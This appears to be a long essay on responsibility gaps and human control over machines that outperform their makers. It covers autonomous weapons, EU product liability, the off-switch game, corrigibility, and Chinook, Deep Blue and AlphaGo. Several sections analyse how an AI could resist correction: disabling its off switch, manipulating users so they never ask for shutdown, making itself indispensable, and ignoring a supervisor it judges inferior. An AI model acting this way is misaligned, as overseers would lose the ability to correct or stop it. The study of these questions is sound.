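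Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers this the least we owe our enemies, and thinks their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, whereas Matthias thought society would have to accept a gap in responsibility. Sparrow thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem only for a while, because combat will eventually become too fast for that.

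Sparrow recognizes that "autonomous" has more than one meaning, and places his weapons between tools and full moral agents. He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but can't fully understand what they are doing. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2018) objects that this idea is incoherent, because a machine can't genuinely make a decision without being responsible for it. This seems wrong, since a four-year-old can decide to hide her father's keys without being responsible for it. But the comparison with children weakens Sparrow's argument. Most of us readily blame the adults who send children into battle for what the children do there, and the possibility that a child will do something unexpected makes sending him worse.

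### The decision to release it

People who decide to release a machine can usually know beforehand that it will make some mistakes. This suggests that we can trace responsibility for those mistakes back to them, as we do with a drunk driver. The best objection is that the driver was already at fault when he drank, whereas a company that tested its lifts properly and warned its customers may have done nothing wrong. In that case, there is no earlier fault to trace the harm back to. Matthias allows that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling lifts without a warning, but he calls this "a different point".

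Himmelreich develops a more careful version of the reply. He says that a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and wouldn't if she didn't. Suppose she sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She doesn't control whether it attacks a particular lorry, because in a similar situation it might have picked another target or none. But she does control whether there is any risk of an attack, since the weapon can't attack unless she sends it.

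Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. One might object that the killer wants somebody dead, while the commander wants no wrongful deaths. So Himmelreich adds a second example, in which the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a risky rescue, and the climber and one of the rangers die. The leader wanted to save the climber, but she must still answer for her decision, even if she isn't to blame.

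Himmelreich's argument is a good reply to Matthias, because the statistic Matthias dismissed describes the risk that the manufacturer controls. It is less effective against Sparrow, because Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the soldiers' deaths and Himmelreich identifies only someone answerable for taking a risk. Himmelreich accepts that control is only part of what makes a person responsible, and he leaves open how unlikely a result must be to fall outside the risk someone took.

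### People who supervise machines

In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google admitted some responsibility. After a fatal Tesla crash that May, the company insisted that the customer is always "in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, uses these cases to argue that people who worry about responsibility gaps wrongly picture machines as acting alone. People give a self-driving car its destination, watch how it performs, and can stop it or update its software. He compares this to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he started the robbery and supervises it.

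Nyholm thinks the difficult question is which people are responsible, and suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. He adds that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. If you choose to use a dangerous device that works at random, you are responsible for what it does.

Some philosophers reply that the car and its passenger aren't acting together. Two people who go for a walk together each intend that the two of them walk, whereas a car can take someone home without intending anything about the pair of them. These philosophers compare using the car to using a police dog, which its handler has to train and keep away from bystanders. The people in charge are responsible on both views, which differ mainly in how they explain that responsibility.

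A more serious difficulty is that Nyholm's supervisor steps in when she is unhappy with what the machine does. If it is better at the task than she is, she will often be unhappy when it is right. Nyholm admits that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost all control of advanced robots, but a superior diagnostic machine isn't such a case either. The hospital can switch it off at any time, but its doctors can't tell from a single diagnosis whether they should.

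Other writers look for responsibility in the organisation around the machine. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), finds it in the military chain of command. For example, the general who approved the weapon might answer for approving it, and the officer who planned the mission might answer for where she sent it. But each may have acted reasonably, and then there is no blame to share. Spreading responsibility also lets everyone blame someone else. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will treat machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement.

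Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person should accept responsibility in advance for what a machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office. Victims would then have someone to turn to, but the office-holder might not deserve blame. Similarly, someone who agrees to take the blame for another person's burglaries may owe the victims money, but hasn't committed the burglaries.

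### Whether a gap exists, and whether it would matter

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a dynamic, flexible process that can extend to new kinds of things. This view has some merit, since we have learned to hold companies responsible even though we can't send them to prison. But a flexible practice can still be unfair. A village might blame an old woman for a drought, and Matthias's complaint was that we might blame programmers in the same way.

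In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks people who worry about these gaps to explain more clearly when they arise and why they are bad. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year and are to blame for 90 of the deaths, while self-driving cars would kill 10 people a year with nobody to blame (the numbers are invented). Hardly anyone would prefer the 100 deaths because someone could be blamed for most of them.

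Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is mostly an objection to wording, since Königs could make his argument without the word "gap". A better reply is that people take more care when they expect others to blame them, although fines and compensation can also make companies careful. The remaining worry is Sparrow's point about families, who may still want someone to explain what happened. It is little comfort to them that deaths have become rarer.

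Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator may feel guilty for years whichever patient she saves, and a machine that made the choice could spare her that guilt. However, someone has to decide what the machine should consider, such as the patients' ages or their chances of survival. That person makes the tragic choice for many patients at once, though perhaps with less distress because he never meets them. A hospital could also avoid defending its policy by blaming the machine.

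In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that the debate has focused on the wrong problem. When a machine does harm, they say, either nobody deserves blame, which isn't a gap, or the blame belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think we should worry instead about control gaps, which exist when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. This shift is useful because people can do something about risk before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't cover everything we want from control. A machine could be safe enough on average even if nobody could correct it when it began to fail. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also divides the problem, into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", arguing that the existing concept is defective.

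### An error no expert could catch

Matthias gives the example of a machine that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Suppose a later machine outperforms every pathologist. To use invented numbers, the best pathologists would miss the cancer in 500 of 10,000 patients who have it, and the machine misses it in 100. A good pathologist would have caught 60 of those 100 cases, but no expert could have caught the other 40. Maria is one of the 40, and she dies of a cancer that doctors could have treated if the machine had found it.

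Nobody could have corrected Maria's diagnosis. Having a pathologist check every slide would have helped the 60 patients, but not Maria, and would have caused more false alarms. If the hospital had a pathologist available and never used her, it may owe an apology for that to the 60, but not to Maria.

The manufacturer could not have known about Maria, but it knew that the machine would miss about one cancer in a hundred. On Himmelreich's view, it controlled this risk when it released the machine, so it has to answer for that decision. It can justify the decision well, because pathologists working alone would have missed cancer in 400 more patients. So the manufacturer is answerable for Maria's death but doesn't seem blameworthy.

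Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap requires that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible, so there may be no gap here. If a pathologist had cleared Maria on the basis of a slide that no expert could read correctly, we wouldn't blame the pathologist. We would also excuse a human for the mistakes machines make where they are furthest ahead of us, so a gap is more likely for the 60 errors that a careful human would have avoided.

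Maria's family does lose an explanation, though. A pathologist could tell them what she looked for and why the slide seemed clear. The manufacturer can describe how it tested the machine, but nobody can tell them why the machine cleared Maria if the network can't be interpreted.

If the story were slightly different, someone would be to blame. Suppose Maria had a rare type of tumour, and the manufacturer knew it had never tested the machine on tumours of that type. Even though no expert could have caught the error on her slide, the manufacturer would be to blame because it could easily have caught the gap in its tests. It would also be to blame if it discovered the problem a year after release and left the machine running, because it still controlled the machine's operation. If the hospital used the machine on liver samples although the manual forbade it, the blame would move to the hospital,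 as it did with Matthias's candle.

Matthias might reply that a machine that keeps learning could change so much that the original tests no longer apply. This is a real problem, but the manufacturer also decides whether the machine keeps learning. The manufacturer could freeze the machine after training or retest it at regular intervals. If it does neither, it can't excuse itself by saying the machine changed.

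### Whom people blame

For "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked members of the public to read about a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control of it. Each driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. But when a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be too easy on faulty cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than leaving the standards to the courts.

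Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested whether people blame a machine because they think it knows about a risk. In "Playing the Blame Game with Robots" (2021), 347 participants read about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The system's abilities varied between participants. The more capable it seemed, the more willing people were to say it knew of the danger, and those who thought so blamed it more. The results also suggested that people blame the human user less when the system is more sophisticated.

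In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) found that observers attributed much more agency to a small humanoid robot when it seemed to fail because it hadn't tried than when it seemed unable to do the task. The observers also held it somewhat more responsible.

Kneer and Markus Christen later presented Sparrow's war crime scenario to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Their 2024 paper, "Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions", reports that participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved. Participants also strongly wanted someone to be punished. John Danaher had predicted in 2016 that this desire would lead to a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

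For "Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI" (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues ran two experiments, with 200 participants each, on responsibility for bail decisions. They distinguished eight meanings of responsibility. Participants blamed human and AI decision-makers to a similar degree, but assigned more responsibility to humans in the senses that concern present and future duties. They expected both to justify their decisions.

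People got more of the blame in Awad's study and less in Kneer and Stuart's. Awad's human driver made a mistake of her own, while Kneer and Stuart's user had left the decision to the machine, which may explain the difference. The makers of a very capable system are probably more like the user, so the public may be inclined to let them off lightly. This is a guess, because the people in these studies were judging short invented stories. A jury that had spent weeks listening to victims and engineers might react differently.

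A government can use surveys to learn whether people would accept a law under which nobody faces punishment. Surveys also count against the idea that the public would hardly notice a gap in responsibility, and they lend some support to Tigard, since people evidently do blame new kinds of things. But they can't show that the blame is fair. Even if nine people in ten blamed the weapon for killing the prisoners, Sparrow could still ask how it deserves punishment if it can't suffer.

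### Product liability in the European Union

A court can order compensation without settling who deserves blame, and EU law has long made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely.

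Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, as long as the manufacturer has control over the product, it remains liable for defects that come from its software or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It has control if it can supply software updates, or if it carries out or authorises changes to the product. This kind of control is close to control of operation, and it doesn't require the manufacturer to foresee or understand anything the machine does.

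Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. The directive's preamble states that people may expect manufacturers to design algorithms that prevent dangerous behaviour, and that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias had argued that manufacturers couldn't fairly be liable for what their machines learned to do. The directive rejects this conclusion for liability, though it can require a manufacturer to pay compensation even if nobody thinks the manufacturer deserves blame.

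Maria's family might still get nothing. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court could decide that a machine that misses far fewer cancers than any pathologist is safe enough. Even if the court found a defect, the manufacturer could argue that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover it while the machine was under the manufacturer's control. The court would apply the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. But a machine that surpasses every expert is unusually likely to have defects that nobody knows how to find.

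Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will apply only to products that go on the market or into service after that date. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. The result for Maria's family may depend on where they live, because the directive allows states to keep existing laws that deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Luxembourg denied it for all products under the old rules, while most other states allowed it.

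## Formal models of a weaker controller and a stronger system

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer controls a product if it can still update it. How much control this ability gives over a machine that outperforms the manufacturer's staff is partly a mathematical question. W. Ross Ashby, who had argued that a chess machine could outplay its designer, gave one of the earliest answers.

### Matching responses to disturbances

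In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby described regulation as a game between two players. D, who stands for disturbances, picks a row of the table below. R, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants an *a*, she can always get one by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. She could also get a *b* every time, or a *c*. If she loses column γ, she can't get an *a* when D plays 3, and she can at best limit the outcomes to two. With only one column left, she has no influence, and D's three moves produce three different outcomes.

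Ashby proved a general version of this. Suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column. R then needs a different column for each row in which she wants the same outcome, and when she runs out of columns she has to accept a different outcome. So the number of different outcomes can't be smaller than the number of D's moves divided by the number of R's moves. With nine disturbances and three responses, there will be at least three outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

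Ashby wrote that no new device could overturn the law of requisite variety, because it is a theorem about possible arrangements of letters in a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a limited tautology and warned that people who take it for an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. The warning is fair, because a real machine may not fit the table.

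A stop switch, for example, carries one bit, the choice between stopping a machine and letting it run. Suppose eight different things can go wrong with the machine, each with its own bad result. If stopping it led to eight new results, one for each fault, the operator could at best cut eight outcomes to four. But stopping a machine often has the same result whatever was going wrong. Ashby extended his law to allow for such repeated outcomes, and in this case one bit is enough to prevent all eight bad results. The operator doesn't need to know which fault has occurred, but, as Wiener argued, she needs to know when to stop the machine.

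An off switch works only if "off" is an acceptable outcome, and it carries far too little information to choose a machine's moves. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, specifying the best one takes five bits, and doing so in 40 such positions takes 200. Pressing the switch ends the game, and the person holding it can add only one bit at a time by choosing whether to press it.

A controller with only two options can achieve more if it can choose repeatedly. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on the Principia Cybernetica website, offers a bacterium as a counterexample to Ashby's law. The bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet this is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poison in a complex environment. Part of the explanation must be that it repeats this choice, since ten two-way choices allow 1,024 different sequences. An operator who can stop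 a machine, adjust it and start it again has the same advantage, as long as no single mistake is ruinous.

Ashby also warned against blaming a system's size for the difficulty of regulating it. The regulator only has to match the variety of disturbances that affect the outcomes someone cares about. A water bath contains an enormous number of molecules, but its thermostat only has to deal with whatever changes the temperature. Similarly, a team that only wants a chess engine to win doesn't need to match the millions of adjustable connections it may have. A much simpler program that can make payments from the company's bank account may be harder to regulate.

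A weak controller can also delegate most of the work of control to a stronger regulator. Ashby imagined a controller, C, who tells a regulator, R, which outcome to aim for. If R is perfect, C has complete control of the outcome without dealing with the disturbances. In chess, the opponent's moves are the disturbances, the engine is R, and its makers are C, who only have to choose the aim. But Ashby assumed that R must obey C.

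### A machine that can disable its off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to obey. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with almost any goal seems to have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In the off-switch game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

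If the human always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The benefit comes from her decision depending on whether the action is good. The robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to random power cuts from lightning.

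People make mistakes, however. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The human judges wrongly with probability *e*, so she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. The robot's expected results are:

- Acting at once: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10
- Deferring: 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*

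Deferring is better when 10*p* − 10*e* is greater than 20*p* − 10, which simplifies to *e* < 1 − *p*.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

Since 1 − *p* is the chance that the robot is wrong if it acts, it should defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Where a machine judges better than its supervisor, it will therefore serve her better by ignoring her, even though its only aim is her good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

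A supervisor who errs more often than the machine may still be worth asking. Suppose she errs 20% of the time and the machine errs 10% of the time on average. The machine's confidence will vary from case to case, and it should ask her whenever it is less than 80% confident, provided her error rate is no higher than usual in those cases. Higher stakes also favour deferring. If the bad outcome did 100 units of harm instead of 10, a machine that was 95% confident should defer to a human who erred up to about 34% of the time, because preventing one disaster would make up for many good actions she blocked.

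The robot acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. If it is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure, it will bypass a human who errs 10% of the time and get an average of 2 instead of 5. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because if it is 60% sure when it should be 95% sure, it will defer to a human who errs 30% of the time and get 6.5 instead of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty lowers its average result more when it has more actions to choose from.

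Another assumption of the game is that the makers have already given the robot the right aim. Because the robot aims at the human's good, her decision whether to switch it off is evidence about how to achieve that aim. A chess engine that aimed only to win would learn nothing useful from seeing her reach for the switch. If it could reason about the switch and disable it, the argument for leaving the switch alone wouldn't apply.

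*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit another assumption, that the human knows how good the action is and the robot doesn't. The reverse is true with a strong chess engine, at least for moves. The original game also lets the robot learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide whether to act.

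### The right to decide and the power to decide

A machine that does not tamper with its off switch may still make all the decisions if its supervisor never has a good reason to overrule it. The same thing happens in companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often limited control over it.

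In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and her subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. At least one would be very bad for her. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and his favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his choice serves her. She has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, he has probability *e*, and each can raise their own probability by working harder.

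If the boss is informed, she chooses her favourite project. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, since she might do much worse by picking another project blindly. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

As an invented example, suppose *B* is 100, *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9 and α is 0.7. She can expect 20 from her own choices and 50.4 from his. She has the right to make every decision, but she makes only 20% of them. He effectively makes 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither of them knows enough to choose a project.

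If the subordinate is instead a machine so far ahead of her that she could not work out which project is best, however hard she tried, then *E* is 0 and she can expect 63. If α fell to 0.2, she could expect only 18. The right to overrule the machine gains her nothing, and her result depends entirely on how capable it is and how well its aim fits hers.

A boss also loses real authority if she has many people to supervise or little time to decide. Aghion and Tirole show that when a product will soon be obsolete, she should investigate less before approving it, because every day of checking uses up some of its useful life. If α, the probability that her subordinate's preferred project is also the best one for her, is high enough, she should approve the proposal without checking at all, so a supervisor who does this isn't necessarily lazy or careless.

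The boss might instead let her subordinate start work without approval and stop him later if necessary, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. If she loses 30 by stopping a project, she will step in when a better choice would gain her 50, but not when it would gain her 20. Similarly, if using an off switch causes a significant loss, operators will use it to prevent larger losses but leave many smaller mistakes uncorrected.

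In the model, one reason for companies to delegate is that a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. This reason may not apply to machines. A chess engine, for example, doesn't search less carefully because someone might reject its move. Its makers can therefore keep the formal right to decide without making its search worse, although this won't give them real authority.

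Someone who knows too little to choose can still demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. If one of the projects would harm the boss, she can refuse to approve any of them until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Likewise, when a chess engine reports a forced checkmate in three moves, a weak player can check it by working through every reply. If the engine only rates a position as slightly better, he has to trust the rating.

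In the basic model, the subordinate's favourite project always benefits the boss at least a little, so she can safely approve it. If his favourite could ruin her, she might do better to reject every proposal she couldn't check.

### What control requires besides obedience

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss would get what she wanted if she knew enough to ask for it. Carey and Everitt's formal definition of control, in *Human Control* (2023), requires the machine to help people know what to ask for as well as obey them. Their example is a very capable chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could ignore a request to shut down by opening a new chat window, or it could steer the conversation so that the user never made the request.

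Carey and Everitt call a machine shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. It must be obedient, meaning that it always shuts itself down, along with any other programs it has set to work, when the user asks, including in response to requests she would never actually make. It must also ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she should expect to be worse off if the machine carries on. Finally, it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would, in expectation, leave her no worse off than a neutral baseline.

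Without the last condition, a machine could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it took over a town's electricity supply, and switching the machine off would now cause a blackout. Even if it obeyed every request and the residents fully understood the situation, they would have good reason never to ask it to shut down.

A user can be vigilant even if she can't recognise a superior machine's mistakes, because vigilance, as defined, requires only that she respond properly to the information she has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that running a machine is worth +10 nine times in ten and −100 otherwise, an average of −1. A user who can't tell the cases apart should shut it down every time and get 0. If a warning light reliably came on in the bad cases, she could let the machine run in the others and average 9. A vigilant user without such information may therefore have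 to give up most of what the machine could do for her.

Carey and Everitt prove that a machine that meets all three conditions gives the user an expected result no worse than the neutral baseline. The machine could still harm her, since an average can include some very bad outcomes.

They contrast this with shutdown alignment, where a machine shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. A chatbot could achieve this by manipulating the user, working out what she values, and then doing the opposite of what she tells it. She would get the shutdowns she needed, but she wouldn't be in control. If she came to care about being obeyed, the chatbot would keep disobeying her.

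This gives a test of control that doesn't depend on the machine already doing what people want. A machine passes if it would still leave people at least as well off as shutting it down would, were they to change their minds. Carey and Everitt show that a machine passes for every change that doesn't make people less vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Obedience alone isn't enough, because a machine can obey every request and still keep people from making the right ones. The test doesn't require caution, so a machine could pass even if people relied on it so heavily that shutting it down would harm them.

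### Building machines that accept correction

Carey and Everitt meant their definition as a version of corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described corrigible machines as ones that tolerate or help with attempts to change them or turn them off, don't try to deceive their programmers, and repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Such a machine must also preserve people's ability to correct any new machines it builds. Carey and Everitt's definition is weaker in one respect, because it would allow a machine to cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people were better off overall.

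One way to make a machine corrigible is to give it a compensating reward when people switch it off, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. But such a machine may also have no reason to prepare for shutdown, and might create other programs that nobody can stop. A later version of the method fixes this but gives the machine no reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt propose telling the machine to pursue its task only in ways that satisfy their three conditions. They admit that checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing what the user really values, but someone who could write that down exactly could simply have the machine pursue it.

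*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) separates obedience and limits on the machine's impact from its other goals, and gives them priority over those goals when the two conflict. Many developers instead train a machine on a single score that combines everything they want from it. Nayebi proves that the machine is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where it and the human can each see only part of the situation. He extends the guarantee to machines that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. If the learned parts are slightly inaccurate, the probability of breaking a safety rule is no longer zero, but it stays below a known limit.

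This removes a weakness of the original game, in which the machine loses its reason to defer as it becomes surer of its own judgement. But the machine also defers when the human is wrong, so it performs worse than it could. A designer might reasonably accept that loss, because it is much easier to check whether a machine obeyed than whether its judgement was good. The guarantee still depends on the learned parts being as accurate as the proof assumes.

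A machine that obeys everyone would be dangerous in another way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It considers it an unsolved problem to build an agent that both accepts legitimate correction and resists misuse. Developers, companies and users may also give conflicting instructions, and someone has to decide which of them take priority.

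In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) model interacting machines that can each ask a human for supervision before acting. In one version, a machine defends against an adversary, and the researchers work out what the defender must believe about the game and the human's rationality to have a reason to ask. Even with an opponent, the machine's deference still depends on how well it thinks the human judges.

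### Whether anyone can prove that a machine is safe

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible even in theory. The argument rests on Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program would do harm. She could take any harmless program, add an instruction to do something harmful when it stops, and use the checker to find out whether the original program ever stops. Turing's proof rules this out, so no such checker can exist.

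The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound, but it concerns a checker that must work for all possible programs. They assume that a superintelligence would include every program a universal computer can run. Designers don't have to build such a machine, or use one they can't check. No general method can determine whether every program will stop, but a program that counts to ten and then ends clearly will. Similarly, a programmer can write a chess program that stops after a fixed number of moves and checks that each move is legal before playing it, even if she understands little about how it chooses them.

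Nayebi proves that if attackers can alter a machine in any way they like, no general method can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible. But he also describes a "decidable island", where the question covers only a limited period and a computer can check the answer in a reasonable time. Such a check can't rule out trouble after the period ends. It also needs an exact definition of what the machine must not do, which is easy to give for an illegal chess move but much harder for harm in general.

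## What makers kept and lost in checkers, chess and Go

Since the 1990s, programs have overtaken the best human players at checkers, chess and Go. Several of the programs' makers have described when they noticed a bad move and what they could do about it. Makers who could no longer outplay their programs could still correct some kinds of mistake.

### Chinook and the solution of checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer began working on Chinook at the University of Alberta in 1989. Its great opponent was the mathematician Marion Tinsley. *Chinook*, Propp's account of their 1994 match in Boston, reports that Tinsley had lost only nine of more than a thousand tournament games in forty years.

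Nobody on Schaeffer's team played at that level, but they had more control over some parts of a game than others. Martin Bryant, their best player, maintained a library of opening moves, which the team could study and change before the match. Robert Lake was responsible for a database that gave the exact result of positions with few pieces left. Between the opening and the endgame, Chinook often had to search for its moves on 16 processors, whose work Paul Lu coordinated. The team couldn't choose these moves beforehand and weren't strong enough to judge them reliably during the game.

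Schaeffer kept control of Chinook's operation and planned to use it to keep Tinsley from tiring. Tinsley was 67 and feared that a tireless program would wear him down. Schaeffer promised that his team would offer or accept a draw in positions that looked drawn, even if Chinook was set to play on. The match ended after six draws, when Tinsley fell ill and withdrew. Tinsley had won an earlier match against Chinook in 1992, so Chinook took the title without ever beating him in a match.

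In 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues announced in *Science* that they had solved checkers, and that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They had worked out the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion of them, and searched from the start of the game until they could connect it to those results. This let them check moves without relying on anyone's skill at checkers. In a position the proof covers, they can find out whether a move turns a draw into a loss, even if they don't understand why. But the proof doesn't cover every position, and it doesn't show which of several drawing moves is most likely to lead an opponent into a mistake.

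Without such a check, people can badly overestimate a program. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes how Romein and Bal tested two top programs for awari, a game in which players move seeds between pits, against a database of perfect play. Experts had assumed both were almost perfect, but the programs played a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

### Deep Blue between games

When Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1997, the rules allowed IBM's engineers to change the program between games. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue moved a rook for no apparent reason. According to the writer Nate Silver, Kasparov suspected that the move came from very deep calculation. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told Silver that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it had picked one at random. The engineers had seen this bug before and thought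 they had removed it. They fixed it the day after the game.

Kasparov was a far better chess player than the engineers, but they understood this move and he didn't, because they could look at how the program had produced it. A maker can therefore sometimes correct a move he isn't good enough to judge, if the fault lies in a part of the program he understands. Looking at the program wouldn't help him with a slightly inferior move that resulted from misjudging a position. For mistakes like that, IBM relied on grandmasters, including Joel Benjamin, who criticised the program's play and helped the engineers adjust how it scored positions.

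### AlphaGo's unlikely moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in Seoul. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, the programmer Aja Huang sat opposite Lee and only placed stones, following instructions on a screen.

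In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the professional commentators, who at first thought it might be a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that only one human player in ten thousand would have chosen it. Its makers could look up this number, but they couldn't judge from it whether the move was good. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now admire the move. If the team had required a professional to approve unusual moves, that rule might well have kept AlphaGo from playing it.

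Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, which AlphaGo had rated equally unlikely. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong on move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was about 70% at that point and collapsed only around move 87, so the team, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, lacked a signal when they needed one. Even with permission to intervene, they would have needed a better move than the program's, and they had no reliable way to find one.

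AlphaGo's misjudgement came from its network's training, so after the match its makers had to correct it by training the network differently. They couldn't delete a faulty line of code, as IBM's engineers could. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, beat an older version 100–0 after three days of training, according to SMARTmania. It was much stronger, but it could still have had blind spots that the older version couldn't exploit.

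### Choosing what the program plays for

AlphaGo's makers trained it to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. When it was ahead, it often gave up points to make the win safer, and some spectators thought these moves were slack. KataGo, a free program created by David Wu, also estimates the score and takes that estimate into account when choosing moves. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that KataGo therefore tries to win by more than half a point, and that its score estimates made it more useful to students than earlier programs. Wu changed how KataGo plays in many positions by changing its aim, without choosing any of the moves himself.

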